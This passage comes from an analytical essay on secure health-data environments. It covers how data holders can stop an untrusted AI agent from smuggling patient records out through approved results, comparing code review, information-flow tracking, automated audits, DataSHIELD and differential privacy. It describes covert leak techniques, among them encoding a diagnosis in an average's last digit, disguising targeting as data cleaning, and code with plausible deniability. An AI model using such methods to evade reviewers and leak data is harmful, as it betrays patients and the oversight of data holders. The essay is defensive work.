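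Each answer carried at most one bit, so the 17 faces took about 170,000 queries. Limiting the queries would have reduced the leak in proportion. With a limit of 1,000, the receiver would have got only a tenth of one picture, but 1,000 bits would still be far more than enough to list the seven patients with the rare diagnosis.

The reconstructed faces were recognisable but not exact copies. Ritchie and colleagues report that protected environments have no agreed threshold for how closely a reconstructed image must match the original before it counts as a disclosure.

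Similarly, the later paper *Robust Membership Encoding* (2019) found that someone can train a model to reveal who was in a substantial part of its training data, which takes much less room than storing whole records. The paper also cites evidence that text-generating models can memorise parts of their training data without anyone intending it.

### Checking a model before release

Ritchie and colleagues found no clear method for a data holder to check whether someone has hidden data in a model. They suggest limiting machine learning to highly trusted researchers, requiring users to show that a model came from a particular piece of code, or auditing every step from the data to the finished model. They argue that detailed review is feasible because researchers rarely ask to release a model.

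These suggestions work better for people than for agents. An agent has no record of trustworthy conduct of the kind they rely on, and it may train many models in a week. Showing that a model came from the submitted code proves little if that code hides the data in the model.

The data holder would be better protected if it trained the model with its own code and accepted only a description of the design from the agent. It would also have to choose the random starting values. This should prevent the agent's code from deliberately hiding data in the model, but it would also rule out new training methods, which may be the reason for the research. The model could still memorise data by accident. Training under differential privacy can limit what a model reveals about any one person, whether the information was hidden deliberately or memorised by accident.

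UK LLC has a simpler rule. Under its December 2025 policy, researchers may not take an AI model out of UK LLC's environment "under any circumstances", whatever the model's type or intended use. The stated aim is to prevent inadvertent breaches through participants' data embedded in a model's parameters. The ban works equally well against deliberate hiding, because it removes the output with the most room for hidden data.

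UK LLC acknowledges that researchers may want to test a model on data from elsewhere or use it in a clinic, and that they can't do either if the model cannot leave the environment. They can share their code with other researchers there, who can retrain the model on the same data.

### The Foresight dispute

The largest British test of these questions is Foresight, a model that predicts a patient's next medical event from earlier ones. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it in NHS England's secure environment on the records of about 57 million people, with names and other direct identifiers removed. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* puts the training data at more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023.

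NHS England paused the project in 2025 after the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected. According to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, the two organisations had not known that the project was using GP data collected for Covid-19 research. RCGP (2025) said it wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". NHS England replied that patient privacy was central to the project and that its data protection officer would carry out a review. The doctors complained about permission and did not report a leak.

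The argument resumed in August 2026, when members of the team published a preprint about the model. medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, responded with a long criticism of how the project had obtained access and of its supporters' claims about it. According to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*, projects under the agreement needed approval from an NHS representative and from the whole board. medConfidential argues in *The Adolescent Health Study* that the research organisation behind the project in effect approved its own access.

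medConfidential also objects to the model as an output. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that very large models embed patient data "in a way no one can check". It proposes that researchers test such models inside the secure environment and release only what they learn, for example that a drug works better for certain groups of patients. Other people can examine and challenge a finding like that. The counting rule supports this argument: a finding of one sentence can carry a few hundred bits at most, while a model of several gigabytes has room for tens of billions.

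In the project's defence, NHS England says that the data and the trained model remain inside the environment at all times and that no outputs leave without oversight. King's College London likewise says that both are under strict NHS control. According to the preprint, as quoted by medConfidential, the researchers had not yet asked to export even their summary measures of performance when the pause began. medConfidential takes this as a sign that the public claims about the model were not based on checked results. It is also evidence that nothing had leaked through approved results, because there were none.

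Both sides therefore accept that the model should stay inside for now. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford quoted by ZME Science, agrees and says protecting patient privacy in such models is an unsolved scientific problem.

The decision will be harder if hospitals want to use Foresight, because they would need its predictions for individual patients rather than a summary of what the researchers had learned. NHS England could keep the model inside and send out only the predictions, but the experiment with the 17 faces showed that a model trained with malicious code can leak training data through its answers alone. Nobody has suggested that Foresight's code was malicious. If a model was trained with an untrusted agent's code, the data holder would have to limit the number of predictions as well as keep the model inside.

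## What can be learned from reading the code

Any data hidden in a table got there through the program's instructions. A code reviewer can read those instructions, while an output checker may have only the table. Ritchie and colleagues expected any check of the code to expose data hidden in ordinary statistics. Whether a check would do so depends on what a reviewer can establish about a program by reading it.

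### Noninterference

The strictest standard a reviewer could apply is noninterference, which means that secret inputs make no difference to anything an outsider can see. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, describe the usual way to show it, which is to compare two runs of a program that differ only in their secret inputs. Let p be the public inputs, such as the list of diagnoses to tabulate, and let s and s′ be any two versions of the secret records. The program is noninterfering if it always satisfies

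output(p, s) = output(p, s′)

A program that prints the hospital's opening hours satisfies noninterference because its output doesn't depend on patient records. A program that counts asthma patients fails, because changing one patient's diagnosis from asthma to pneumonia lowers the count by one. Every useful analysis of the records also fails, since a result that didn't depend on them would reveal nothing about the patients. A reviewer who insisted on noninterference would therefore have to reject all research on the records.

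### Deciding what may be released

The data holder therefore needs a rule for what a program may reveal. Computer scientists call the deliberate release of secret information declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give the example of publishing the average from a secret database of salaries, and ask whether someone could misuse the calculation to extract individual salaries. They classify the rules by what a program may release, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. For the hospital, the main issue is what the program may calculate from the records and release.

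Sabelfeld and Myers proposed a precise rule of this kind, called delimited release, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*. The data holder specifies the permitted figures, f(s), and accepts a program only if

whenever f(s) = f(s′), output(p, s) = output(p, s′)

In other words, someone who already had the permitted figures would learn nothing more from the output.

Suppose the hospital permits one figure, the average stay of all 10,000 patients. The stays add up to 52,000 days, so the average is 5.20. The agent's program calculates this correctly and then looks up patient 4,721. If she has the rare diagnosis, the program makes the last digit odd and prints 5.21. If she doesn't, it makes the last digit even and prints 5.20.

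To apply the rule, the reviewer imagines a second version of the records in which she has asthma and everything else is the same. The true average is 5.20 in both versions, but the output differs, so the program breaks the rule. An output checker who saw only 5.21 would have no reason to object.

The rule also catches what researchers call laundering. A program could overwrite every patient's length of stay with that of patient 4,721 and then take the average. The last step is the calculation the hospital approved, but the result is that one patient's length of stay. The program fails because the rule compares its output with the average of the original records.

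Delimited release cannot correct a bad choice of permitted figures. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that allows a system to release up to four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits will have the whole number after a few purchases. Similarly, if the hospital permits the release of the average stay for any group, an agent can work out one patient's stay from the averages for a group with and without that patient, even if each program follows the rule.

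The rule also doesn't account for how hard it is to work backwards from a permitted figure. If the hospital allows the release of encrypted patient numbers, and no two numbers have the same encrypted form, the rule accepts a program that prints the unencrypted numbers.

### Tracking where the data goes

Software can do some of this checking without trying every possible version of the records. One method, information-flow tracking, labels each input as secret or public and follows the labels through the program. The sum of a secret number and a public one is labeled secret, so the software raises an alarm if the program copies that sum into a public result.

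A program can also leak sensitive data without copying it. Suppose it sets a public value to 0, then changes it to 1 if patient 4,721 has a rare diagnosis. The value now shows whether she has it. Sabelfeld and Myers call this an implicit flow because the information passes through a branch, a point where the program does different things depending on a condition.

A monitor that only tracks a program as it runs can miss an implicit flow. For example, a program might set a public value to 0 and change it only if a patient has a certain diagnosis. If she doesn't have it, the monitor detects only a public value being set to 0, but the receiver can infer from the 0 that she doesn't have the diagnosis. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that confidentiality depends on all the paths a program could take, so one run cannot establish it.

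Static analysis avoids this problem by examining the program without running it. When it reaches a branch that depends on secret data, it treats every change inside the branch as secret, whichever path the program would take on the real records. It would therefore flag the change from 0 to 1 even if the patient did not have the diagnosis.

Both methods raise false alarms. To be safe, a monitor that tracks labels during a run has to keep treating values as secret after a secret branch, so it labels more and more of the program secret. Sabelfeld and Myers report that this "label creep" makes such systems too restrictive for general use. Static analysis is more precise, but it also rejects some harmless programs. For example, a program that sets a public value to 0 if a patient has asthma, and also to 0 if she doesn't, reveals nothing. A simple checker would still reject it because it changes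 a public value inside a secret branch.

Statistical programs are difficult to check with a tracker because almost everything they calculate depends on patients' records. The tracker will label every finished table secret, and somebody still has to decide whether the table may be released. The tracker can help by showing which columns each figure depends on. In the example, it would show that the average stay depends on the diagnosis column, which an overall average does not need. But if the hospital had asked for the average stay for each diagnosis, that dependence would be expected and the reviewer would learn little from it.

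Geoffrey Smith writes that a program that passes such an analysis can be run safely, but that various difficulties have limited the method's use in practice. The guarantee also covers only what the analysis assumes an attacker can observe. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a program can convey information through its running time or by failing to finish.

### Why review cannot be complete

There is a general argument that no review can catch every leak. It rests on three claims:

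- No method can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it leaks.
- A program can behave well on mock data and leak only on the real records.
- Much of the code that runs belongs to libraries, ready-made collections of code that the reviewer has not read.

The claim about methods follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes rather than of its code. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

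No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it leaks data. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P and, if P finishes, prints a patient's diagnosis. The second program leaks exactly when P finishes, so a procedure that could detect every leak could also determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

A reviewer may reject safe programs, so they don't need a procedure that judges every program correctly. If a program runs a long, unexplained calculation before printing a table, the reviewer can send it back without working out whether the calculation ever finishes. Rice's theorem rules out a reviewer who is right about every program, but not one whose only mistakes are rejecting safe ones.

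The hospital can reduce those mistakes by restricting the language. If programs may only filter, group, count and average, with no general loops, they always finish, and software can list the rows and columns behind each figure. This excludes many legitimate methods, but an agent can rewrite a rejected analysis in minutes, while a researcher might need days. The danger is that an agent can also learn from repeated rejections what the reviewer fails to notice.

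The claim about mock data is true of testing. If the mock file has 500 rows, a program can adjust digits only when a file has more than 5,000, and no trial run will show the adjustment. But a reviewer can still read that instruction in the code. The hospital can require an explanation for every branch that the trial run never reached. Some of these branches will be legitimate, such as one that handles a kind of missing entry absent from the mock data. The hospital can add those cases to the mock data and run the program again.

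The hospital can supply its own fixed versions of libraries and refuse all others, which programmers call pinning. An agent then can't bring in an altered library, and the hospital can vet each version once instead of with every submission. The hospital still has to trust code that few people have read in full. An agent might also use an obscure feature of an unaltered library, and a reviewer who didn't know about that feature could miss its effect.

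A data holder can also require simple code, with no branch on an individual's record unless the agent gives a reason for it. A line that names patient 4,721 would then stand out. But an agent could identify the same patient by description, with a rule that "corrects" the hospital stays of patients aged 87 from a certain district who have a certain rare diagnosis. If only one patient fits, the rule branches on her record, but it looks like ordinary data cleaning. The reviewer might need to ask how many patients the rule affects, and only someone with access to the records can answer.

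### Free code and human reviewers

The most flexible design that data holders use lets analysts write whatever code they like and relies on people to read it. PySyft works this way in its strictest setting.

*PeQES* (Meißner, Engelmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a version for psychological surveys that assumes researchers may be fully malicious. The researchers submit their analysis script before anyone collects data. An ethics board audits the script, considers whether its output could identify participants, and signs it cryptographically. The researchers also publish it so other specialists can look for problems. Once the survey closes, the platform runs the signed script exactly once and returns only the results.

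An agent on such a platform could not alter its program after approval or run dozens of variants. But the board must still notice any leak in the script it approves. Meißner and colleagues assume that the board acts honestly, but an honest board can misread a program.

### The Underhanded C Contest

The Underhanded C Contest shows how misleading a readable program can be. Akesson (2009) writes in *Leaky redaction* that entrants submit a C program that would pass a code review but secretly does something harmful that they could explain away as a bug. The 2008 task was to black out rectangles in an image while secretly keeping the hidden part recoverable from the output file.

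*2008 Winners* (Xcott Craver, 2009) reported that the contest received more than 100 entries. John Meacham won with a 55-line program for a type of image file that stores the brightness of each colour as an ordinary number, with 0 for the darkest. Inside the rectangle, the program replaced every digit with a zero, so 7 became 0, 83 became 00 and 214 became 000.

Image software reads 0, 00 and 000 as zero and shows a black rectangle. But the number of zeros written for each value reveals how many digits it originally had, and so roughly how bright that point was. If the rectangle covered black text on white paper, the ink would become 0 and the paper 000, which should be enough to read the text.

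Meacham said the program had "great plausible deniability". Handling the file one character at a time avoided a problem with a standard C function, and a version that didn't leak would have been more complicated or buggy. A reviewer who asked for simpler code might therefore have preferred the version that leaked.

An agent could make the same "mistake" in a hospital table. If its program hides figures by replacing each digit with an asterisk, 88 becomes \*\* and 214 becomes \*\*\*, so the masked cells still show roughly how large the numbers were.

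The next two entries depended more on C itself. In Avinash Baliga's second-place program, an error message was too long for the memory set aside for it. The message overwrote the value that should have blacked out the pixels, so two bits of the original survived. Linus Akesson's third-place program left out a pair of parentheses, so it wrote twice as much data as it had redacted. The extra data came from the original image, which was next to the redacted data in memory.

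Python and R, the languages most analysts use, normally prevent this kind of memory error. They would not prevent Meacham's leak, because it needs only ordinary text handling. The hospital could prevent the leak by reading the redacted image and saving it again with its own software, which would write every zero the same way.

The contest did not measure how often reviewers miss such code, and the winners were the best of many attempts by skilled programmers. However, the judges knew that every entry was dishonest, while a hospital's reviewer wouldn't know whether there was anything to find. Even so, Craver wrote that working out what all the entries did "wasn't easy".

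### An automated audit

Software can check far more code than a person can. In *PASTA-4-PHT*, Welten, Kindermann and colleagues (2024) built an automated audit for the Personal Health Train, a system that sends analyses to hospitals instead of collecting their data in one place. Each "train" packages the analysis code with all the software it needs to run.

The audit searches the code for passwords, keys and known dangerous patterns, and checks the libraries against public lists of security flaws. It can also apply the operator's own rules, such as a list of forbidden commands. It then scans the whole package and runs it on test data in a simulated hospital, where it measures processing, memory and network traffic. It compares the number of problems with thresholds the operator has set and recommends whether to accept the train, but the operator makes the decision.

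To test it, Welten and colleagues planted six faults:

- a command that loads outside data in a way that could run hidden instructions
- a database query open to injected commands
- an outdated library with known flaws
- a private key written into the code
- an insecure operating system in the package
- a connection to outside servers

The audit found all six faults. In the last case, it detected 14.7 kilobytes of outgoing traffic. But none of the faults was a leak through an allowed result, so the test doesn't show whether the audit could find that kind of leak.

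Welten and colleagues also audited five trains from earlier studies. In the table, "serious" means that the scan rated a problem high or critical.

| Task | Lines of analysis code | Size of package | Problems found in the code | Serious problems in the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting patients | 47 | 1.02 GB | 2 | 2 |
| Skin lesion statistics | 220 | 1.22 GB | 0 | 148 |
| Skin lesion model | 460 | 5.65 GB | 0 | 0 |
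| Breast cancer statistics | 44 | 1.02 GB | 0 | 148 |
| Breast cancer model | 696 | 7.07 GB | 0 | 148 |

Almost all the problems came from the software packaged with the analyses. The breast cancer statistics took 44 lines of code, which a person could read in a few minutes, but the package was about a gigabyte. This supports using software to check libraries. Welten and colleagues acknowledge that the audit does not separate relevant problems from irrelevant ones, so someone has to go through them by hand. They also acknowledge that they chose their thresholds somewhat arbitrarily.

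The program that makes the last digit of an average odd or even would probably pass this audit. It needs no password, flawed library or outside connection, and its output is the same size as a legitimate program's. The operator could forbid code that mentions individual patient numbers, but that wouldn't block the rule about 87-year-olds, which doesn't mention any.

Welten and colleagues also warn that a determined attacker could write a train that behaves harmlessly during the audit and maliciously at the hospital. They suggest that blocking outside communication while the train runs may work better than trying to detect it in advance. Blocking would stop the train from sending records directly to an outside server, but the approved results would still leave the hospital.

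### A menu of reviewed functions

Analysts using DataSHIELD, a system for analysing health data held at several sites, choose from a menu of functions, such as one that makes a table and one that fits a regression. They cannot submit their own programs. Welten and colleagues report that DataSHIELD's developers review each function by hand before including it in a release. Reviewers therefore examine each function once instead of reading every analysis. *Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research*, a study across hospital data warehouses, used DataSHIELD partly because it prevents analysts from running arbitrary code on the hospitals' servers.

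*DataSHIELD* (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards in the DataSHIELD software. A filter on the server blocks any command that is not on a permitted list. Some functions store their result on the server, and others return a summary to the analyst. By default, the server refuses any table with a cell of one or two people, and any regression with more than about one coefficient for every three records. Data holders can change these limits, but analysts can't. The regression function also withholds the predicted value for each person, which ordinary statistical software would provide.

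In *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023) recovered individual values using only the permitted functions. They worked with invented records from DataSHIELD's tutorial. By combining many averages and covariances (a covariance measures how two sets of numbers vary together), they reconstructed 250 body mass index values from one server's records, with a largest error of about two trillionths.

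Every call passed the system's checks, which protect privacy when an analyst uses a function once but not when the analyst combines hundreds of results. Adding random errors to the results did not help, because an attacker with unlimited calls could repeat the attack and average the errors away. A strict privacy budget stopped the attack, but calculating a single covariance used up the whole budget.

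Huth and colleagues showed that the attack could also work on platforms where users write their own models. A reviewer there would have to recognise the attack in code that appears to fit a simple regression. They hoped that publishing the attack would help reviewers recognise it.

In *Statement*, their October 2022 reply, DataSHIELD's developers Avraam, Burton and colleagues said that the limits were meant to stop single-step disclosures. For attacks that take several steps, they relied on formal agreements with users and on logs of every command. They argued that software could be trained to recognise these attacks in the logs because they have to call certain functions in a particular order, whereas a single-step disclosure would look just like a valid analysis.

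DataSHIELD's developers also restricted which functions were available by default. In the version that Huth and colleagues attacked, the default setting was "permissive", according to DataSHIELD's *Version 6.2.0* release notes, and data holders had to choose a stricter one. By version 6.3, the default setting blocked eight functions that known attacks of this kind could use. In August 2025, Wheater (2025) announced in *dsBase and dsBaseClient 6.3.4* a stricter setting that blocked two more functions, to fix a disclosure problem with the existing settings.

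DataSHIELD's default settings, as described in 2025, still allowed functions for selecting groups of patients. *'dstidyverse'*, which describes an add-on for DataSHIELD, warns that an analyst could use such functions to isolate one record by subtraction. Avraam and colleagues list stricter settings that block the functions known to allow this, but those functions are also useful for ordinary research.

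A menu still protects much better than free code against a program such as one that changes the last digit of an average, because the data holder's own code calculates the figure.

Svennblad, Delcoigne and colleagues (2026), two of whom are DataSHIELD developers, write in *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* that the system assumes honest-but-curious users and offers no formal worst-case guarantee. They know of no real attack of the kind that Huth and colleagues demonstrated. If one happened, they say, the logs would make it easy to identify the user, and the data holder could bar that user or their whole institution. The threat of losing access might make an institution more careful about the agents it deploys, but the data holder could bar anyone only after someone had recognised the attack in the logs, by which time the records would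 already have left the data holder.

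## Differential privacy as a limit that does not depend on intent

A code reviewer can stop only the leaks they recognise. Differential privacy limits how much the results can reveal about any one person, even through a leak that nobody has noticed. A data holder usually achieves it by adding random noise to the results. Bailie (2026) stresses in *Big Data, Differential Privacy and National Statistical Organisations* that differential privacy is a property of the process that turns records into results, and that many different processes can have it.

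### The definition

Let D be the hospital's patient file, and let D′ be the same file with one patient's data removed or changed. Let M be the whole process that produces the results, including the noise, and let S be any set of possible results. The process satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of files and every set S,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one patient's data can change the probability of any result. Her data can make a result at most about 1.11 times as likely at ε = 0.1, and about 2.72 times as likely at ε = 1. Delta (δ) allows for rare exceptions, and the simplest version of the definition sets it to zero.

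Noninterference, the strictest standard for code, requires the same output whatever the records contain. Differential privacy is weaker. It covers changes to one patient's data at a time and allows them to slightly alter the probability of an output, so the code can still produce useful results.

Some data holders define ε by comparing only files with and without one patient's record. Changing a record then counts as removing it and adding a new one, so their ε can correspond to as much as 2ε under the definition above. A published ε means little unless the data holder also states which comparison it used.

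### Noise on a count

The usual method for a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random error, positive or negative. The probability of an error of size x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Changing one patient's data moves a count by at most 1, so it changes the probability of any particular result by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

The average size of the error is 1/ε, and 95% of errors are smaller than about 3/ε. At ε = 0.1, the hospital's 214 younger asthma patients might appear as 205 or 226. The noise is equally large for every count, so it hardly affects a total of 10,000 patients. But the published count of the 7 patients with the rare diagnosis would be below zero about a quarter of the time.

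A figure needs more noise than a count does if one patient can change it by more. Statisticians call the largest change one patient can make to a figure its sensitivity. A figure with a sensitivity of 30 needs noise 30 times as large as a count does.

### What epsilon means for one patient

Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that a particular patient has the rare diagnosis. With δ at zero, the results can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, the odds can therefore rise no higher than 2.72 to 1, a probability of about 73%.

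| Epsilon | Average error in a count | A 50% belief can rise to | A 10% belief can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 95% | 69% |
| 7 | 0.14 | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The starting belief has to include whatever the neighbour could learn from the same analysis run without her data, such as a general link between her line of work and a disease.

Epsilon also limits membership inference. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) explains that the true positive rate of any test can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate. In the earlier example of a disease registry, 25,000 exact averages let an attacker identify about 972 of the 1,000 patients while wrongly flagging one non-member in 1,000. If the hospital released all those averages with a combined ε of 1, the attacker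 could expect to identify fewer than 3 patients at the same false positive rate. The limit weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 3, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 5% faces almost no limit.

### Adding up the losses

Under the composition rule, epsilons add up when several analyses use the same patients' data. Suppose the hospital sets a privacy budget of 1 and the agent uses it up in ten runs of 0.1. Each run can multiply the neighbour's odds by at most 1.105, so ten runs can multiply them by at most 2.72. His belief can therefore rise from 50% to at most 73%, even if the agent chose each run after seeing the previous results. Once the budget is used up, the hospital has to stop releasing results about these patients.

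Dividing the budget makes each answer less accurate. A single count at ε = 1 would have an average error of 1, while each of the ten runs has an average error of 10. If the agent requested the same count ten times and averaged the answers, the typical error (the standard deviation) would still be about 4.5, compared with 1.4 for the single count. An attacker can average away the noise only by continuing to ask, which the budget prevents.

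Under a second rule, post-processing, nobody can increase the privacy loss by working on the released results alone. An accomplice can combine them, run them through a decoder or compare them with another hospital's file, and the limit still holds. The rule also lets the hospital adjust the results, for example by changing negative counts to zero. Kifer and colleagues recommend giving researchers the unadjusted figures as well, because removing negative counts biases later estimates upwards.

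### Why a secret code does not get around the limit

The definition applies to every set of results S, including the set an accomplice would read as a signal. For the earlier program that hides patient 4,721's diagnosis in the last digit of an average, S is the set of averages that end in an odd digit. Without noise, the result always falls in S if she is ill and never does if she isn't, so the program does not satisfy differential privacy for any ε.

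Suppose the hospital's software adds enough noise to meet the definition at ε = 0.1. If an odd digit appears half the time when the patient doesn't have the diagnosis, it can appear at most about 55% of the time when she does. An accomplice who was 50% sure she had the diagnosis could become at most 52.5% sure after seeing the digit. The same limit would apply if the agent used a different code, such as the order of the rows, as long as the guarantee covered everything in the release.

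The hospital doesn't need to find the code or decide whether the agent is honest. It can even publish its noise-adding software, as long as it keeps the random numbers secret. Kifer and colleagues say that if all users share one privacy budget, the protection holds "no matter how those users behave", even if they pool their results to expose one person.

Differential privacy protects a patient even from someone who knows every other record. An agent's program is close to that position, because it runs on the full file and can subtract everyone else's contribution before it reports a figure. *Statistical Privacy* (2025) argues that assuming this much knowledge tends to exaggerate the real privacy loss. That is a fair objection for an ordinary table, whose readers don't know the other records, and their uncertainty hides part of what a count reveals about one person.

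### What the guarantee depends on

The data holder's own code has to add the noise after the agent's program has finished. If the agent's program supplied the noise, the supposedly random values could encode a diagnosis. Trusted code can also be faulty. Kifer and colleagues report known weaknesses in how existing systems handle fractional numbers, and attacks that exploit running time. They add that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program satisfies differential privacy, so the data holder has to build the protection around the agent's program.

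Every release has to count towards the privacy budget. An exact table generally has no finite ε, even if it passes the ordinary output checks, so once it leaves the protected environment, the budget no longer limits what someone can learn from all the results together. The same is true of an error message that depends on the records, or an exact figure in an old annual report.

The system also has to limit each patient's total effect on the final figure. Repeated rows, which can get a low count past ACRO, also make noise designed for a change of 1 too small, because a patient with 40 rows can change a count by 40.

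The hospital might count any stay over 30 days as 30 days. At ε = 0.1, the total for 10,000 patients would have an average error of 300 days, or 0.03 days per patient. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the patient who stayed 340 days now counts as 30, which lowers the average stay. The hospital also has to choose the cap without looking at the records, or use part of the privacy budget to choose it.

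In a Facebook project to give researchers data on the links people shared, capping each user's contributions was difficult. Kifer and colleagues, some of whom advised the company, describe how Facebook protected single actions, such as one click or one "like", instead of everything a user had done. An ε of 0.001 per action adds up to 1 for someone with 1,000 actions and 3 for someone with 3,000. Facebook chose its settings so that 99% of users had protection similar to the full guarantee, but the most active users had less. In a hospital, the same approach would give the weakest protection to the people who are ill most often.

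Agents that could pool their results have to share one budget. If ten agents each had a budget of 1, their combined results could raise a 50% belief to 99.995%. Kifer and colleagues consider separate budgets acceptable for groups that sign contracts not to share results. Such a contract can bind the institutions that deploy the agents, but it is a weak safeguard if the agents are copies of one model. Sharing one budget is safer, but Kifer and colleagues expect many groups to exhaust it very quickly.

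### When delta is not zero

Many systems allow a small δ so that they can add less noise. Bailie calls this version of the definition "nonsensical" because it permits processes that plainly disclose records. With 10,000 patients and a δ of 1 in 10,000, a process could satisfy the definition while publishing one randomly chosen patient's complete record, or while having a 1 in 10,000 chance of publishing the entire file.

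Kifer and colleagues point out that for many forms of noise, every δ above zero has a corresponding finite ε, so δ is roughly the chance that the protection is somewhat weaker than stated, not the chance of a catastrophic failure. Their argument is convincing if the data holder chooses the form of noise. It would not help if an untrusted agent could submit any process that met the formal definition, because the agent could choose one of Bailie's. A data holder that allows a nonzero δ should therefore choose the process itself and keep δ far below one divided by the number of patients.

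### Facts that many people share

Differential privacy gives weaker protection to facts about groups. For a group of k people, the limit becomes kε. At ε = 0.1, three members of a family have the protection of ε = 0.3, which is still strong. For 100 people, kε is 10, so their data can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000.

This weakness matters in practice. Suppose 100 workers from one factory came to the hospital with the same poisoning. The agent requests the number of such patients at ε = 0.1, and a reader decides in advance to treat any answer above 50 as proof of the incident. The reader would be wrong only about 0.3% of the time, whether the true number was 0 or 100. The count reveals almost nothing about whether a particular worker was among the patients, but it reveals the incident, which the factory's owner may want to keep secret.

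Differential privacy gives hardly any protection to secrets about the whole dataset. Suppose a retailer has a million customers and total sales of €200 million, and counts at most €1,000 of spending per customer. At ε = 0.1, the average error in the total is €10,000, or 0.005%. An agent asked for total discounts could put total sales in the discounts cell instead. The noise would be correct and the table would look normal, but a competitor who knew about the substitution could read the sales figure from it.

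The hospital's counts have similar room for hidden data. At ε = 0.1, a count between 0 and 10,000 can take about 160 values spaced widely enough for a receiver to distinguish them 95% of the time. By the counting rule used earlier for ordinary results, each count can carry about 7 bits. The agent can't use those bits to reliably reveal one patient's diagnosis, but it can use them to reveal a fact that depends on dozens of patients, such as how many died after a certain operation. A data holder who must keep such facts secret still needs code review, fixed formats or recomputation.

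### The loss of accuracy for small groups

Statistical offices object that noise most distorts figures about small groups, which are often the reason for collecting detailed data. Slides from NIST, the US standards institute, on its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* warn that this can create or amplify systemic bias. A hospital that planned its services from noisy counts could easily overlook a minority with few patients.

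Surveys pose a further problem because each respondent stands for many people. Bailie, then at the Australian Bureau of Statistics, gives the example of a survey estimating that 750,000 people in an invented country of a million like potatoes. If the sample size of 1,500 is public, one answer can change the estimate by about 667. At ε = 1, the published figure is 749,516, which is accurate enough to use. If the sample size is also secret, the definition has to allow for a survey in which one person represents the whole country. The published figure is then 272,288, with a margin of error more than twice the population. Treating the sample size as public solves the problem for a simple random sample, but Bailie says more complex survey designs need further research.

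Defenders of noise reply that the alternatives also damage the statistics. *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (2025) argues that every method of protecting confidentiality degrades the results in some way. A minimum count of 10 would remove the 7 patients with the rare diagnosis from the table, while noise at ε = 1 would still show that there were about 7. Analysts can also allow for the noise if the office publishes its method for generating it. Bailie agrees that this is an advantage but thinks the calculations are probably too difficult for typical users of official statistics.

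### The choice of epsilon

No agreed value of ε separates safe results from unsafe ones. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) cites one source that used 0.1 and another that accepted anything below 10. Its reviewers worry that organisations may use the name "differential privacy" to imply a guarantee that a large ε does not provide. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, Desfontaines shows how little ε = 7 guarantees, since it allows an attacker's suspicion to rise from 10% to more than 99%, but notes that large values are used in practice.

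The value of ε varies widely in real deployments. For the redistricting tables of the 2020 US census, the Census Bureau set a total ε of 19.61, of which 17.14 was for data about people. When deciding which links had enough public shares to include, the Facebook project added noise with a scale of 5, which corresponds to ε = 0.2 for a single share. These figures are not directly comparable, because the census figure covers a person's data and the Facebook figure covers one action. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that values in industry span a wider range than those in academic research, and that companies disclose too little about their settings.

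An ε of 17.14 allows the results to multiply the odds that a guess about someone is right by about 28 million, so the formal guarantee offers almost no protection. Desfontaines acknowledges in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the bureau chose its settings to keep the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, not to provide strong provable guarantees. Noise at this level may still stop real attacks. According to the *Consensus* framework, the bureau's experiments showed that a larger ε can protect against one.

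That defence is reasonable for a statistical office whose own staff design the tables, since they do not want to expose anyone. It does not apply to an untrusted agent, which can design its program to leak as much as the limit allows. The program could report 1 if patient 4,721 has the rare diagnosis and 0 if she doesn't. With Laplace noise at ε = 17.14, a receiver would read the answer correctly about 9,999 times in 10,000. The figure would be 70% at ε = 1 and 52% at ε = 0.1, barely better than guessing. A hospital that wants protection from a malicious agent therefore needs a much smaller ε than the census used.

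Bailie argues that the choice should also depend on how sensitive the data are, how much the office trusts its users and what the public thinks, and that the office should revisit it as public opinion changes. *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) notes that the public now learns about deployments mainly through technical papers, blog posts and talks. A registry would make it easier to compare settings, but it could not show that any of them is safe, because it would only list what others have chosen.

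### Many regressions and one budget

A single research paper can also use up a privacy budget. Suppose an agent's analysis has 40 regressions with 12 coefficients each, or 480 figures. If they share a budget of 1 equally, each gets an ε of about 0.002. Even if the figures were simple counts, each would be off by 480 on average. Regression coefficients can be even harder to protect, because one unusual patient may change them a lot. In Huth and colleagues' tests of DataSHIELD, one covariance was enough to use up a strict budget.

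Better accounting reduces the problem. If the hospital accepts a small δ, the total loss from k analyses with an ε of e₀ each grows roughly as

e₀ × √(2k × ln(1/δ))

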